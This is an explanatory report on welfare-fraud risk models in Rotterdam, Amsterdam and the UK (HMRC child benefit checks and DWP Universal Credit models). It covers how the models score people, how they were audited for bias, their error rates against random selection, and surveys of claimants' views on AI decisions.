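Australia's Ombudsman criticised the aged care tool without testing whether its results were right. An auditor with access to a model can run it on thousands of records and see whose scores rise. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports tested two Dutch models this way, both trained on past welfare investigations. Rotterdam used a black-box model with hundreds of inputs for about four years. Amsterdam tried to build a simpler, fairer model and abandoned it after a pilot of a few months.

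### What auditors can learn from each kind of access

An auditor who has the model file can score anyone, including invented people. The code shows how the developers built the model, and the training data show whose cases it learned from. Auditors can find some faults without knowing who broke the rules. According to a government answer to parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2021), the research organisation TNO found that a welfare algorithm in the Dutch town of Nissewaard gave different results for the same input, and the town stopped using it.

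To find out whether a model wrongly flags one group more often than another, an auditor also needs to know what investigators found when they checked each person. Rotterdam withheld those findings. After almost two years of requests, the city gave Lighthouse the code, the list of inputs and the model file. It refused to share the training data, but accidentally included real records, without names, in a file of charts. Lighthouse could therefore measure who got high scores, but not how many of those people had done nothing wrong.

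Amsterdam gave Lighthouse Reports its code and documents at once. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual outcomes, so it ran Lighthouse's tests itself and returned totals for each group, which Lighthouse had to trust. Lighthouse saw no sign of manipulation, but the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

### How Rotterdam's boosted trees produced a score

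From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients with a model the consultancy Accenture had helped build. Each year the city typically investigated 1,000 to 1,500 of the people with the highest scores. The model was trained on 12,707 earlier investigations, according to PS News (2023). The training data labelled anyone who had broken the rules as "fraud", even if they had done so by accident.

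The model consisted of 500 decision trees. Each tree sorts people by up to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person is a woman, and assigns a value to everyone who ends up on the same branch. The method is called boosting because the software fits the trees one after another, each to the errors that the earlier ones have left. If the first trees give too high a value to young people who always keep their appointments, a later tree can subtract something for them. The score is

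risk score = s(t₁ + t₂ + … + t₅₀₀)

where t₁ is the person's value from the first tree and s converts the total into a number between 0 and 1.

The addition is easy, but the trees contain up to 4,500 questions in total, and the effect of one answer depends on the others. For example, having a child may raise a woman's score but barely change a man's. To tell a mother how many points her child had added, a caseworker would have to run the model twice, once with the child and once without.

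The 315 inputs included age, gender, neighbourhood, languages, relationships, mental health and dozens of details about contact with the city. Some were caseworkers' opinions, including comments on a person's appearance. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), a report by an advisory committee on the Rotterdam case, points out that the data recorded free-text notes only as present or absent. A note praising someone's punctuality was therefore recorded the same way as a complaint.

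Rotterdam's own evaluation found its model 50 per cent more accurate than random selection. About 21 per cent of the people the city had investigated at random had broken a rule. If "accurate" refers to the share of selected people who had broken a rule, 1,000 investigations would find about 315 cases with the model and 210 without it. The other 685 people selected by the model would have been investigated despite having broken no rule. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's accuracy chart for Lighthouse, called the model "essentially random guessing". This is a little harsh if the 50 per cent figure is right, but the improvement is much smaller than that of the German model for jobseekers, which found almost three times as many long-term unemployed people as a lottery would have.

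*Gekleurde technologie*, a 2021 report by the city's audit office, found that Rotterdam also did not evaluate whether its algorithms worked better than older methods. The city therefore had little idea whether it needed such a complex model. A short rule based on missed appointments and late paperwork might have done as well.

### Who scored high in Rotterdam

Lighthouse first compared how often different groups of real people in the training data scored above the threshold for the riskiest tenth. People who had not passed the city's Dutch language requirement were almost twice as likely to be above it as those who had, and people with money problems were more than twice as likely as those without.

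Such gaps can come from other differences between the groups. Lighthouse therefore made two copies of every record, changed one fact in one of them and scored both. When it changed only the language requirement, people who had not met it were still more than 1.5 times as likely to exceed the threshold. When it changed all the inputs on Dutch skills together, the ratio was 2.2. Women were 1.25 times as likely as otherwise identical men to exceed the threshold. In the first comparison, parents' share of the high-risk group was 1.7 times their share of the data, but giving everyone one child raised the number of people above the threshold by only 9 per cent.

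Small effects added up when several characteristics changed together. Lighthouse edited every record to describe a migrant mother, then to describe a single Dutch man. The records were more than five times as likely to exceed the threshold when they described a migrant mother.

Age had by far the strongest influence on the risk score, and younger people scored higher. The training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample of the same size would have included about 880. The model therefore had few examples of the group it ranked as riskiest.

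These gaps do not prove that the model was wrong about any group. If young recipients make more mistakes on their forms, an accurate model will rank them as higher risk. But past investigations do not reliably show who makes mistakes, because the city chose some people through anonymous tips and others through campaigns against particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. About half of the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21 per cent in the random sample.

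Changing one fact can also create unlikely people, such as a 65-year-old with a toddler. Lighthouse repeated its tests on synthetic records, generated to resemble the real ones, and mostly got similar results. Women still scored higher than otherwise identical men. In the simple comparison, however, men in the synthetic records were slightly more likely than women to exceed the threshold.

### What a high score led to

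According to Lighthouse, some people with high scores only had to show documents such as bank statements. Investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly searched the laundry and counted toothbrushes to look for signs of an undeclared partner. Small errors led to reduced benefits, large repayment demands or the loss of the whole benefit.

The city gives a milder account. In *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), Gemeente Rotterdam told councillors that the model selected people only for a periodic interview with an income consultant, who checked whether the benefit still fitted their situation. Consultants followed the same procedure for people chosen at random. Fraud investigations were separate, began with a specific tip or signal, and used no algorithm.

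Both accounts may be true of different cases, since an interview can uncover something that leads to a tougher investigation. Using the same procedure for everyone should have reduced automation bias, but it did nothing about the unequal burden of being selected. El Aazani and colleagues note that people find even the invitation stressful because it can feel like an accusation.

People had little chance to object to their selection. The audit office found that people invited could not properly see what part the algorithm had played. El Aazani and colleagues add that an honest explanation would have been useless, because it would have listed how many decision trees had selected the person for her age and how many for her living arrangements. They advise cities to use simpler methods, such as logistic regression, and to name the criteria in the invitation letter. They accept age and missed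 appointments as criteria, but reject gender, postcode, low literacy, number of children and caseworkers' impressions.

Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021, two years before Lighthouse published its audit. The city had changed the inputs four times and could not remove the bias it found in its own tests. By September 2023 it had paused work on a replacement.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model meant to replace the caseworker who decides which new welfare applications go to investigators. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the main aim as protecting people from debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare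 AI* (2025) reports that the city expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine. This kind of model also adds up many small trees, but each tree normally uses only one input. Adding together all the trees for that input gives a single curve, which the developers can draw on a graph. The formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

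where p is the risk score, b is a constant and fᵢ(xᵢ) is the height of input i's curve at the applicant's value. The last sum is optional and covers selected pairs of inputs whose effects depend on each other.

In an invented example, b is −0.40 and a woman's curves add 0.25 for an earlier benefit, 0.30 for her assets and 0.20 for having four addresses on file, while the other inputs add nothing. Her total is 0.35, which gives a score of 0.59. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56, so she would face an investigation. If two of the addresses are clerical errors, removing them changes the address curve's contribution to −0.05, which lowers her total to 0.10 and her score to 0.52. A caseworker could work through these steps by hand with such a model, but not with Rotterdam's.

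The model's 15 inputs included earlier benefits, income, assets and the number of addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can indirectly reveal ethnicity. But the model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, so it could reproduce the habits of the people who had chosen and judged those cases. The city admitted that its label, "investigation-worthy", was open to interpretation.

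The training data also contained far too many problem cases: more than half were labelled as such, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people. If 7 per cent of real applicants deserve an investigation and otherwise resemble the training cases, an applicant who scores 0.56 has only about a 9 per cent chance of deserving one. Someone reading the model's curves would not see this error, because the curves could have the right shapes while the model's constant was wrong.

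### Testing for bias and reweighting the data

The city tried the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff investigated the flagged cases again, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The differences by citizenship and nationality appeared even though nationality was not one of the model's inputs.

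Lighthouse's figures for the first model show how much the verdict depends on the measure. The last row is calculated from the others.

| First model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Chance that an applicant with nothing to investigate was flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
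| Share who merited investigation | 47% | 60% |

The model looks harsher towards non-Dutch applicants on three of the four measures, but harsher towards Dutch applicants on the fourth, the share of flags that were wrong. When the true rate of errors differs between groups, an imperfect model generally cannot treat them equally on all four measures.

Amsterdam wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of each group's applicants who were wrongly flagged. But if the model had wrongly flagged 14 per cent of both Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, those with nothing to investigate would still have faced unequal risks. Their chance of being flagged would have been 26 per cent if they were Dutch and 35 per cent if they were not, because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate.

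To reduce the gap, the city reweighted the training data, which means counting some past cases more heavily than others when fitting the model. In the textbook version of the method, the weight is

weight = (share of cases in the group × share of cases with the label) / (share of cases with both)

Suppose 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants are labelled "investigation-worthy". Each labelled Western applicant then gets a weight of (0.5 × 0.5) / 0.2 = 1.25, and each labelled non-Western applicant gets 0.83. The weights are reversed for applicants without the label. After weighting, each group has the equivalent of 50 labelled applicants, so the model is less likely to treat signs of a foreign background as signs of risk. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in these directions.

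After reweighting, Western and non-Western applicants were wrongly flagged at almost the same rate in the city's tests. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. However, the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the disadvantage of full-time parents, which the city had not tested for. Reweighting uses nationality only in training, whereas the separate cut-off scores that Rodolfa and colleagues tested would have required Amsterdam to use each applicant's nationality when deciding whom to flag.

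### The pilot

The city then ran Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, while the city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, gives April to July.

When an application was flagged, one enforcement officer checked whether it deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and someone from another department made the final decision. The city wrote instructions and trained staff to reduce automation bias. Staff who handled unflagged applications could still refer them to the investigators.

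Smart Check flagged more people than the city had intended, and was hardly better than caseworkers at picking out applications with real problems. The bias also reversed, so that women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Caseworkers had shown the same pattern in the city's earlier tests.

Sources disagree on whether the pilot compared the model directly with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center describes staff reviewing the same applications alongside the model. Lighthouse says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two. If so, the benchmark was how caseworkers had done on earlier applications, which may have been easier or harder to judge.

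Lighthouse thinks the threshold was too low, as one would expect given the unrepresentative training data. Raising it would have reduced the number of flags. Lighthouse found the reversal harder to explain, and chance may have played a part. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were men and that the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of them, or 80. A rate 22 per cent higher for women would mean 98 wrong flags, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 25 per cent of the men, chance would be a much less likely explanation. Lighthouse's written account gives the size of the gap but not the number of wrong flags.

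In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. The pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, said the team could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. He and others wanted about 12 more months to improve it, but Groot Wassink said he would have found it very hard to justify a model with such bias. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by Deloitte.

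### A successful test or a bad idea

De Koning thought Amsterdam had behaved scientifically because it tried the model without assuming it had to work. The evidence partly supports him. Amsterdam discovered within months that its model did not perform as earlier tests had suggested, whereas Rotterdam used a weak model for years. Amsterdam also measured its caseworkers' bias, which few agencies do before they automate a task.

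But the pilot exposed real people to investigation. Amsterdam could have had Smart Check score applications for another year without acting on the scores, while caseworkers carried on as before, and investigated a random sample to see whether the model or the caseworkers were right. This would have taken more staff time, but nobody would have been investigated because of the model.

The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded Amsterdam to use fewer inputs and to leave out age. But in March 2022 it still called for the project to end, arguing that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. That figure excludes the many honest mistakes that the city was also looking for, which can leave people in debt. But by the city's own figures, more than half of its investigations of applications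 found nothing wrong.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that removing bias against migrants as a whole could leave bias against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain areas. The result for parents suggests that he was right to worry about groups the city had not checked. A pilot of 1,600 applications would contain few people from such small groups, so it could hardly have ruled out bias against them. His deeper objection, which no accuracy test can settle, was that a government should not judge people by patterns in other people's past behaviour.

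Caseworkers also judge people by patterns. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, points out that stopping it meant returning to a process with its own biases. If caseworkers flag 7 per cent of 1,600 applications and more than half of those flags are wrong, at least 56 people are investigated needlessly. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agrees that the old process was discriminatory. The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times. *Afdoening motie*, a 2024 draft letter from Gemeente Amsterdam, says that a second person checks every benefit decision. This check may correct a wrong refusal, but it happens too late to prevent a needless investigation.

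Some critics would rather see cities offer people help than investigate them. In Rotterdam, the trade union FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) asked the city to help recipients with their paperwork instead of profiling them. El Aazani and colleagues would allow more kinds of profiling if the purpose were to offer help. A wrongly flagged family would then receive an unnecessary phone call about its forms, so many of the disputes about fair error rates would matter less. De Zwart suggests using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

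### What a readable model changed

| | Rotterdam | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | About 30,000 existing recipients | New applicants |
| Inputs | 315, including age, gender and language | 15, without age, gender or nationality |
| Model | 500 boosted trees | Mainly one curve per input |
| Bias tests | An unused script, then internal tests and two outside reviews | Tests before and after reweighting, and in the pilot |
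| First contact after a flag | An interview with an income consultant | None until an officer had confirmed the flag |
| Time in use | 2017 to 2021 | A few months in 2023 |

Because Smart Check used a short list of inputs, the Participation Council could debate specific ones, and it got the list changed before the pilot. Staff could see which facts had raised an applicant's score, so they could check those facts for errors. Rotterdam's recipients had neither of these benefits, which Rudin expects from interpretable models.

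Amsterdam found the bias only by comparing outcomes between groups. The model's readable curves did not show it, because nationality was not an input and so had no curve. Someone auditing a black box would make the same comparison. Lighthouse also learned much about Rotterdam's unreadable model by changing one input at a time, which it could do because it had the model file. For system-level oversight, access to the model and its outcomes mattered more than whether the model was readable.

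The two cities do not provide a fair test of simple models against complex ones, because they scored different people for different purposes and neither published a comparison of its model with a simpler or more complex one on the same cases. Harry Bodaar, an Amsterdam policy adviser, later said it was perhaps unfortunate to start with "one of the most complicated systems". Smart Check was simple for a machine-learning model, but it still depended on thousands of past investigations whose labels the city did not fully trust.

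Random checks would have helped both cities more than a better algorithm. El Aazani and colleagues recommend running them continuously alongside any profiling. Rotterdam knew only from random investigations that about 21 per cent of its recipients had broken a rule. A random sample shows how common errors are, which groups make them, and whether a model finds more of them than random selection would. It also means investigating some people whom nobody has reason to suspect, so the city has to make the checks as light as it can.

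## British benefit checks by data matching and machine learning

Two British agencies have published figures on how their checks performed on live benefit claims, one using a simple check and the other a machine-learning model. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, suspended child benefit for families whose travel records showed a flight out of the country but no flight back. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses machine learning on requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. The model selects which requests staff should examine before the department pays.

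These figures have two weaknesses. The agency that runs the check also decides what counts as an error. And it mostly examines the people it selected, so it learns how many of them were eligible but rarely how many ineligible people it missed.

### A flight out and no flight back

Child benefit pays £27.05 a week for a first child and £17.90 for each further child, and claimants generally have to live in the UK. HMRC may hear nothing from a family between a child's birth and 16th birthday, so it can keep paying people who have moved abroad. To find them, HMRC sent claimants' names, addresses, dates of birth and National Insurance numbers to the Home Office, which matched these details with airlines' passenger records and sent back the names of those who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks (National Audit Office, *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error*, 2026).

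This rule is easy to understand, but the data had gaps. Airlines submit passenger details before departure, so the records include people who never boarded. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions one such family, whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. The data covered only flights, so people who flew out and came home by ferry or train seemed to still be abroad. So did people who flew from Belfast and returned through the Republic of Ireland, as Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed 'cavalier' over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* reported.

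HMRC knew that travel data alone could not establish where someone lived. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first looked for a current British job in employers' tax records and dropped anyone who had one. When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, those staff were not yet available. HMRC considered the job check too complicated for their temporary replacements and moved it to the end of the process. For travel to most European countries, it also began sending people a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. The travel data now covered five years instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. Some families came under suspicion for absences before their child was born.

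In both the pilot and the rollout, HMRC stopped payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, and only then asked for proof of residence. HMRC thought the pilot justified this because 61 per cent of the suspended families proved ineligible. But the other 39 per cent, about 1,400 families, had lost their payments by mistake, even though HMRC had checked for employment first.

### How many suspended families were eligible

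HMRC suspended Child Benefit payments to 23,794 families between August and October 2025. At first it said it was confident that most suspensions were correct, according to Revenue Benefits' *HMRC Child Benefit checks*. In January 2026, Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reported the 17,000 figure that much of the press repeated. HMRC then found mistakes in its records and lowered the number of eligible families to 13,700, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026).

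HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), gave the latest count in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee. By 27 July, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 families as eligible and 9,300 as ineligible, with 100 cases still open. About six in ten of the suspensions were therefore wrong. In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 families (90 per cent) were eligible.

The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* gives a lower figure of "over 8000". This seems to leave out the families HMRC cleared by checking tax records after suspending their child benefit. The table uses the audit office's figures from April 2026.

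| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by job check before suspension | 527 | 0 |
| Suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Suspended, then cleared by job check | 0 | 5,327 |
| Suspended, then confirmed eligible in other ways | 1,411 | 8,829 |
| Ineligible | 2,245 | 9,010 |
| Still open | 0 | 628 |

Moving the job check explains fewer than half of the wrongful suspensions. If HMRC had kept the check at the start, about 5,300 families would have kept their payments, but about 8,800 eligible families would still have lost theirs. The split is approximate. In the parliamentary answer *Child Benefit*, Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson (2026) said HMRC could not completely separate the families it had cleared through tax records from those who sent evidence.

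The true number of eligible families may be higher, because HMRC ends payments to people who do not reply. In January it had about 5,600 open cases in which it deemed the claimants to have left the country because they had not responded. It closed most of these cases as ineligible in February. Someone who lives abroad may well not answer a letter sent to a British address, but someone who is ill or overwhelmed by 70 questions may not answer either. HMRC's count of ineligible families has since fallen by about 300, apparently because people asked it to reconsider.

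### What HMRC saved and what it changed

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, or about £6,300 for each ineligible family. A family with one child receives about £1,400 a year, so HMRC must have counted several years of payments. The estimate therefore depends on how long HMRC would otherwise have kept paying. HMRC had forecast savings of £366 million over five years from the whole scheme, with a return of about £14 for every £1 spent. Marks now expects the savings to be lower.

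These estimates leave out the cost to eligible families. If HMRC suspends payments for ten weeks, a family with two children goes without about £450 until HMRC pays the arrears. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls about the rollout but could not tell the National Audit Office how long families waited on average for their payments to resume. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation.

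HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026. Before it suspends payments, it now checks for employment in Britain and gives families a month to reply. The travel data include ferries and trains, and HMRC leaves out Northern Ireland residents who travelled to Ireland. It asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four, and people can submit the evidence online.

By late July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650. Almost half of the closed cases were ineligible. This share is higher than the 39 per cent in the first rollout, but the early figures may mislead because HMRC usually takes longer to close ineligible cases. In the first rollout, the ineligible share of closed cases rose from 8 per cent in December to 41 per cent in February.

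The month's notice is probably the most valuable change, because it protects every eligible family that replies with proof in time, however poor the data match is.

### A learned model for advance payments

New Universal Credit claimants can ask for an advance to live on until their first regular payment, and repay it later. Fraudsters exploited this when DWP began accepting requests online. According to a letter from Peter Schofield (2025), then DWP's permanent secretary, the department received around 100,000 fraudulent requests in 18 months, worth £100 million to £150 million.

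DWP once required every claimant to attend an appointment before it paid an advance. Since 2021 it has used a model fitted to the outcomes of past requests to estimate the probability that a new request is fraudulent. Staff examine the high-risk requests and approve or decline them.

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment, explains that staff receive a control group of randomly chosen requests alongside those the model selected. Staff see no risk scores and do not know which requests came from the model. This should largely prevent automation bias, in which staff defer to the model's output.

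DWP says the model is about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as the control group. This ratio does not show how often the model is wrong. If staff reject 2 per cent of requests in the control group and 6 per cent of those the model flags, 94 of every 100 flagged requests are false alarms. The ratio is the same if staff reject 20 and 60 per cent, but then 40 of every 100 are false alarms.

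The model's direct savings are small. Schofield told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that it had saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected. That is about 2,300 rejections a year, while DWP pays 1.4 million advances. Schofield credited DWP's controls as a whole with preventing much more fraud. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that DWP did not say whether the savings had exceeded the model's cost.

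A false alarm also does less harm than in the child benefit scheme, where HMRC cut off a regular income for weeks. When the model flags a loan request that staff then approve, the median delay is one day longer than for requests approved automatically. A day can matter to someone with no money for food, and the median does not show how long the slowest cases take.

### Fairness by age and nationality

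DWP's assessment compares how often the model flags each group's requests and how often staff then reject the flagged ones. DWP regards the result as good if both figures are higher for the same group. Both were higher for claimants under 35 than for those aged 35 to 44. The model also flagged older groups more often, but staff rejected a smaller share of their flagged requests. It flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, and staff rejected about the same share of each group's flagged requests. DWP saw "minimal concerns of discrimination" but decided to retrain the model.

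As with Amsterdam's first model, a group can face more needless checks even if the model's flags are no less reliable for that group than for others. If DWP's model flags non-UK nationals twice as often and staff reject the same share of each group's flagged requests, non-UK nationals are twice as likely to wait needlessly. DWP's comparison also counts every rejection as correct, so it would not reveal staff prejudice.

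The Independent Monitoring Authority, which oversees the rights of EU citizens in Britain, examined classified information about the model and accepted DWP's assurance that nationality is not one of the risk factors (IMA, 2026). Nationality could still have an indirect effect. Amsterdam's first model did not use nationality, yet it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones.

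DWP could not test for bias by race or disability because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its optional equality questions. Trendall quotes Amnesty International's warning that such systems may be "untestable for discrimination". He also counts 17 fields where DWP withheld details in its transparency record, which has the same title as the fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. DWP says it withheld the details because they could help fraudsters.

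### Targeted Case Reviews and the 2026 test

DWP is now testing machine learning in a much larger programme, Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check whether existing Universal Credit claims are correct. The programme started with lower-risk claims from the pandemic, according to CPAG's *DWP's targeted case review*, and millions of people will face a review in the coming years.

In 2026, DWP disclosed a limited live test of a model that helps select Universal Credit claims for review. DWP's permanent secretary, Sarah Healey, said the model would help officials prioritise cases and that human judgement would remain central, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. She said existing safeguards and equality standards would apply, and that DWP would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected.

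A DWP spokesperson said the reviews had saved £1.7 billion. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) put the savings up to March 2025 at £581 million. If DWP counted both figures in the same way, most of the £1.7 billion was saved after that date. That total covers the whole programme, so it is not evidence that the new model works.

The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, found that 21 per cent of reviews identify a payment error. The National Audit Office puts the figure at 20 per cent for 2024–25, lower than DWP had expected. About four in five people reviewed are therefore being paid correctly.

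This is also the best argument for a learned model. To find 21,000 errors at the current rate, DWP has to review 100,000 claims, 79,000 of which are correct. If a model raised the rate to 30 per cent, DWP would need to review only 70,000 claims, sparing 30,000 people with correct payments a review.

Claimants learn little about why DWP selected them. DWP's privacy policy mentions that it may use artificial intelligence to prevent fraud, but DWP says some of the model's criteria must remain confidential, so a claimant may not be able to tell whether an error in her records led to the review. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 people who had been through a review and questions how DWP can keep the process fair.

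### What the member of staff decides

DWP promises that a member of staff will always decide the cases selected for review. That person decides whether the payment is correct, but not whether the claimant should have been reviewed. By the time the decision is made, the claimant has already had to gather evidence and worry about losing her income.

HMRC gave a similar assurance, telling the National Audit Office that staff made each suspension manually. But after removing matches for reasons such as the claimant's death, HMRC suspended payments to all 23,794 families whose cases it took up in the first rollout. In the busiest week it opened 5,240 enquiries. Staff had a travel record but not the job check or an answer from the family, so they had little basis for refusing to suspend anyone.

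To show that its human check is real, an agency could publish how often staff disagree with the software, what information they have and how long they spend on each case. If they almost never disagree, either the software is extremely accurate or the check adds little. HMRC's later figures show that the software behind its suspensions was not extremely accurate.

DWP has stronger evidence for its advances model because its staff do not know which requests the model selected. If they reject those requests three times as often as random ones, they must be responding to something in the requests. This does not prove that the rejections are correct. DWP could ask a second person to judge a sample of them without seeing the first decision. Since a declined advance does not end the claim for Universal Credit, it could also check how many of the 7,000 rejected requests came from people who later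 received the benefit. If many did, DWP would have reason to re-examine those rejections.

### Random selection as a baseline

To find out how much a selection method adds, an agency can calculate

lift = (share of selected claims with an error) / (share of randomly chosen claims with an error)

The child benefit pilot allows a rough estimate of lift because HMRC started with a random sample of 200,000 claimants. It classed 2,245 of them as ineligible, or 11 in every 1,000. Checking everyone in the sample would have found these claimants and any others whom the travel data missed. Among the matches HMRC investigated, 537 in every 1,000 were ineligible. This was at most about 48 times the rate in the whole sample, or about 24 times if the travel data missed half of the ineligible families.

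The lift of DWP's learned model was only about 3. Comparing it with the simple match is unfair to the model, because moving abroad usually leaves a trace in travel records, while a false request for an advance may leave no such obvious sign. The maximum possible lift also depends on how common errors are. If a third of all requests were fraudulent, even a perfect model could not exceed 3. The simple match was much better than random selection, but it did far more damage than the learned model because HMRC stopped payments before asking claimants.

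Random checks also show what a model misses. DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure fraud in advances, according to Schofield. It estimates the annual loss from fraud and error at between zero and £60 million. The model saves at most about £1.7 million a year, so it could be stopping anywhere from less than 3 per cent to nearly all of the losses that other controls miss.

For Universal Credit as a whole, DWP has a better baseline. Specially trained staff review a random sample of claims each year, as DWP's *Background information and methodology note* explains. DWP estimates that overpayments fell to 8.5 per cent in the year to March 2026, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). That figure is a share of the money paid, so it is not directly comparable with the 21 per cent of reviews that find an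 error.

DWP could compare the new model directly with random selection by mixing random claims with those the model selects, as it does for advances. If staff found errors in 20 per cent of the random claims and 30 per cent of the model's, 500 reviews of each kind would be enough to show that the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. Five hundred random reviews would be a small addition to a programme that will reach millions.

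## What claimants and the public accept in survey experiments

Random reviews can show DWP how often a model is wrong, but not how many mistakes people would accept for a faster decision. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked 3,249 people in the US and UK about this trade-off. Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let AI decide benefit claims, and non-claimants tended not to realise this.

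### What a week is worth

In the first study, a sample of 987 Americans that matched the population in age, sex and ethnicity imagined a benefit application that public servants would decide in eight weeks. An AI program would decide sooner but make more false rejections (refusals of people entitled to the benefit). Participants saw 36 combinations of speed and accuracy and rated their preference for each from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program).

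Participants in the second study answered similar questions about Universal Credit in the UK. The third was a conjoint experiment, in which Americans chose between two AI programs. In each study, about half of the participants gave their own view, and the rest predicted how the other group (claimants or non-claimants) would answer.

| | US, February 2022 | UK, September 2022 | US, December 2024 |
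|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987 | 1,462 | 800 |
| Share who were claimants | 20% | 48% | 50% |
| Wait with public servants | 8 weeks | 4 weeks | 40 working days |
| Time saved by AI | 1 to 6 weeks | 0 to 3 weeks | 0 to 50% of the wait |
| Additional false rejections | 5 to 30% | 0 to 20% | 0 to 50% |

The first two studies give an exchange rate between speed and accuracy:

exchange rate = (rise in willingness per week saved) / (fall in willingness per extra percentage point of false rejections)

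In the US sample, saving a week raised the average answer by as much as 2.4 extra percentage points of false rejections lowered it. In the UK sample, the figure was 5 percentage points. In an office with 10,000 eligible applicants, the US rate means 240 more wrongful refusals so that the others hear a week earlier, or one for about every 40 weeks of waiting saved. The UK rate means 500, or one for about every 20 weeks.

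The two countries may differ less than these figures suggest. Saving a week shortened the American wait by an eighth and the British wait by a quarter. In both samples, people accepted a rise of about 0.2 percentage points in false rejections for each 1 per cent cut in the wait, and the conjoint experiment produced the same ratio. Participants may therefore have judged the time saved as a share of the whole wait, although the studies also differed in other ways, such as the range of options.

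It is less clear what participants thought they were accepting. If public servants wrongly reject 10 per cent of eligible people, "5% more false rejections" could mean 15 per cent or 10.5 per cent. The conjoint experiment removed this ambiguity by telling participants that public servants wrongly rejected 30 per cent and that 10 per cent more meant 33 per cent, as Dong and colleagues explain. On that scale, saving a week was worth a rise from 30 to about 30.75 per cent, or 75 more wrongful refusals among 10,000 eligible people. An agency that read the American rate of 2.4 as percentage points would allow three times as many.

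UK respondents slightly preferred public servants to an AI program that was exactly as fast and accurate (the average answer was 45.4). That average would stay roughly the same if the program were a week faster but made 5 percentage points more false rejections, so the exchange rate also does not mean that people wanted the AI program.

### Why claimants are more reluctant

On a 100-point scale, claimants' answers averaged 5.9 points lower than non-claimants' in the first American study and 5.7 points lower in the British one. These gaps are modest, and answers varied much more within each group. If answers followed bell curves with the spread that Dong and colleagues report for the UK, a randomly chosen claimant would be more reluctant than a randomly chosen non-claimant about 56 per cent of the time.

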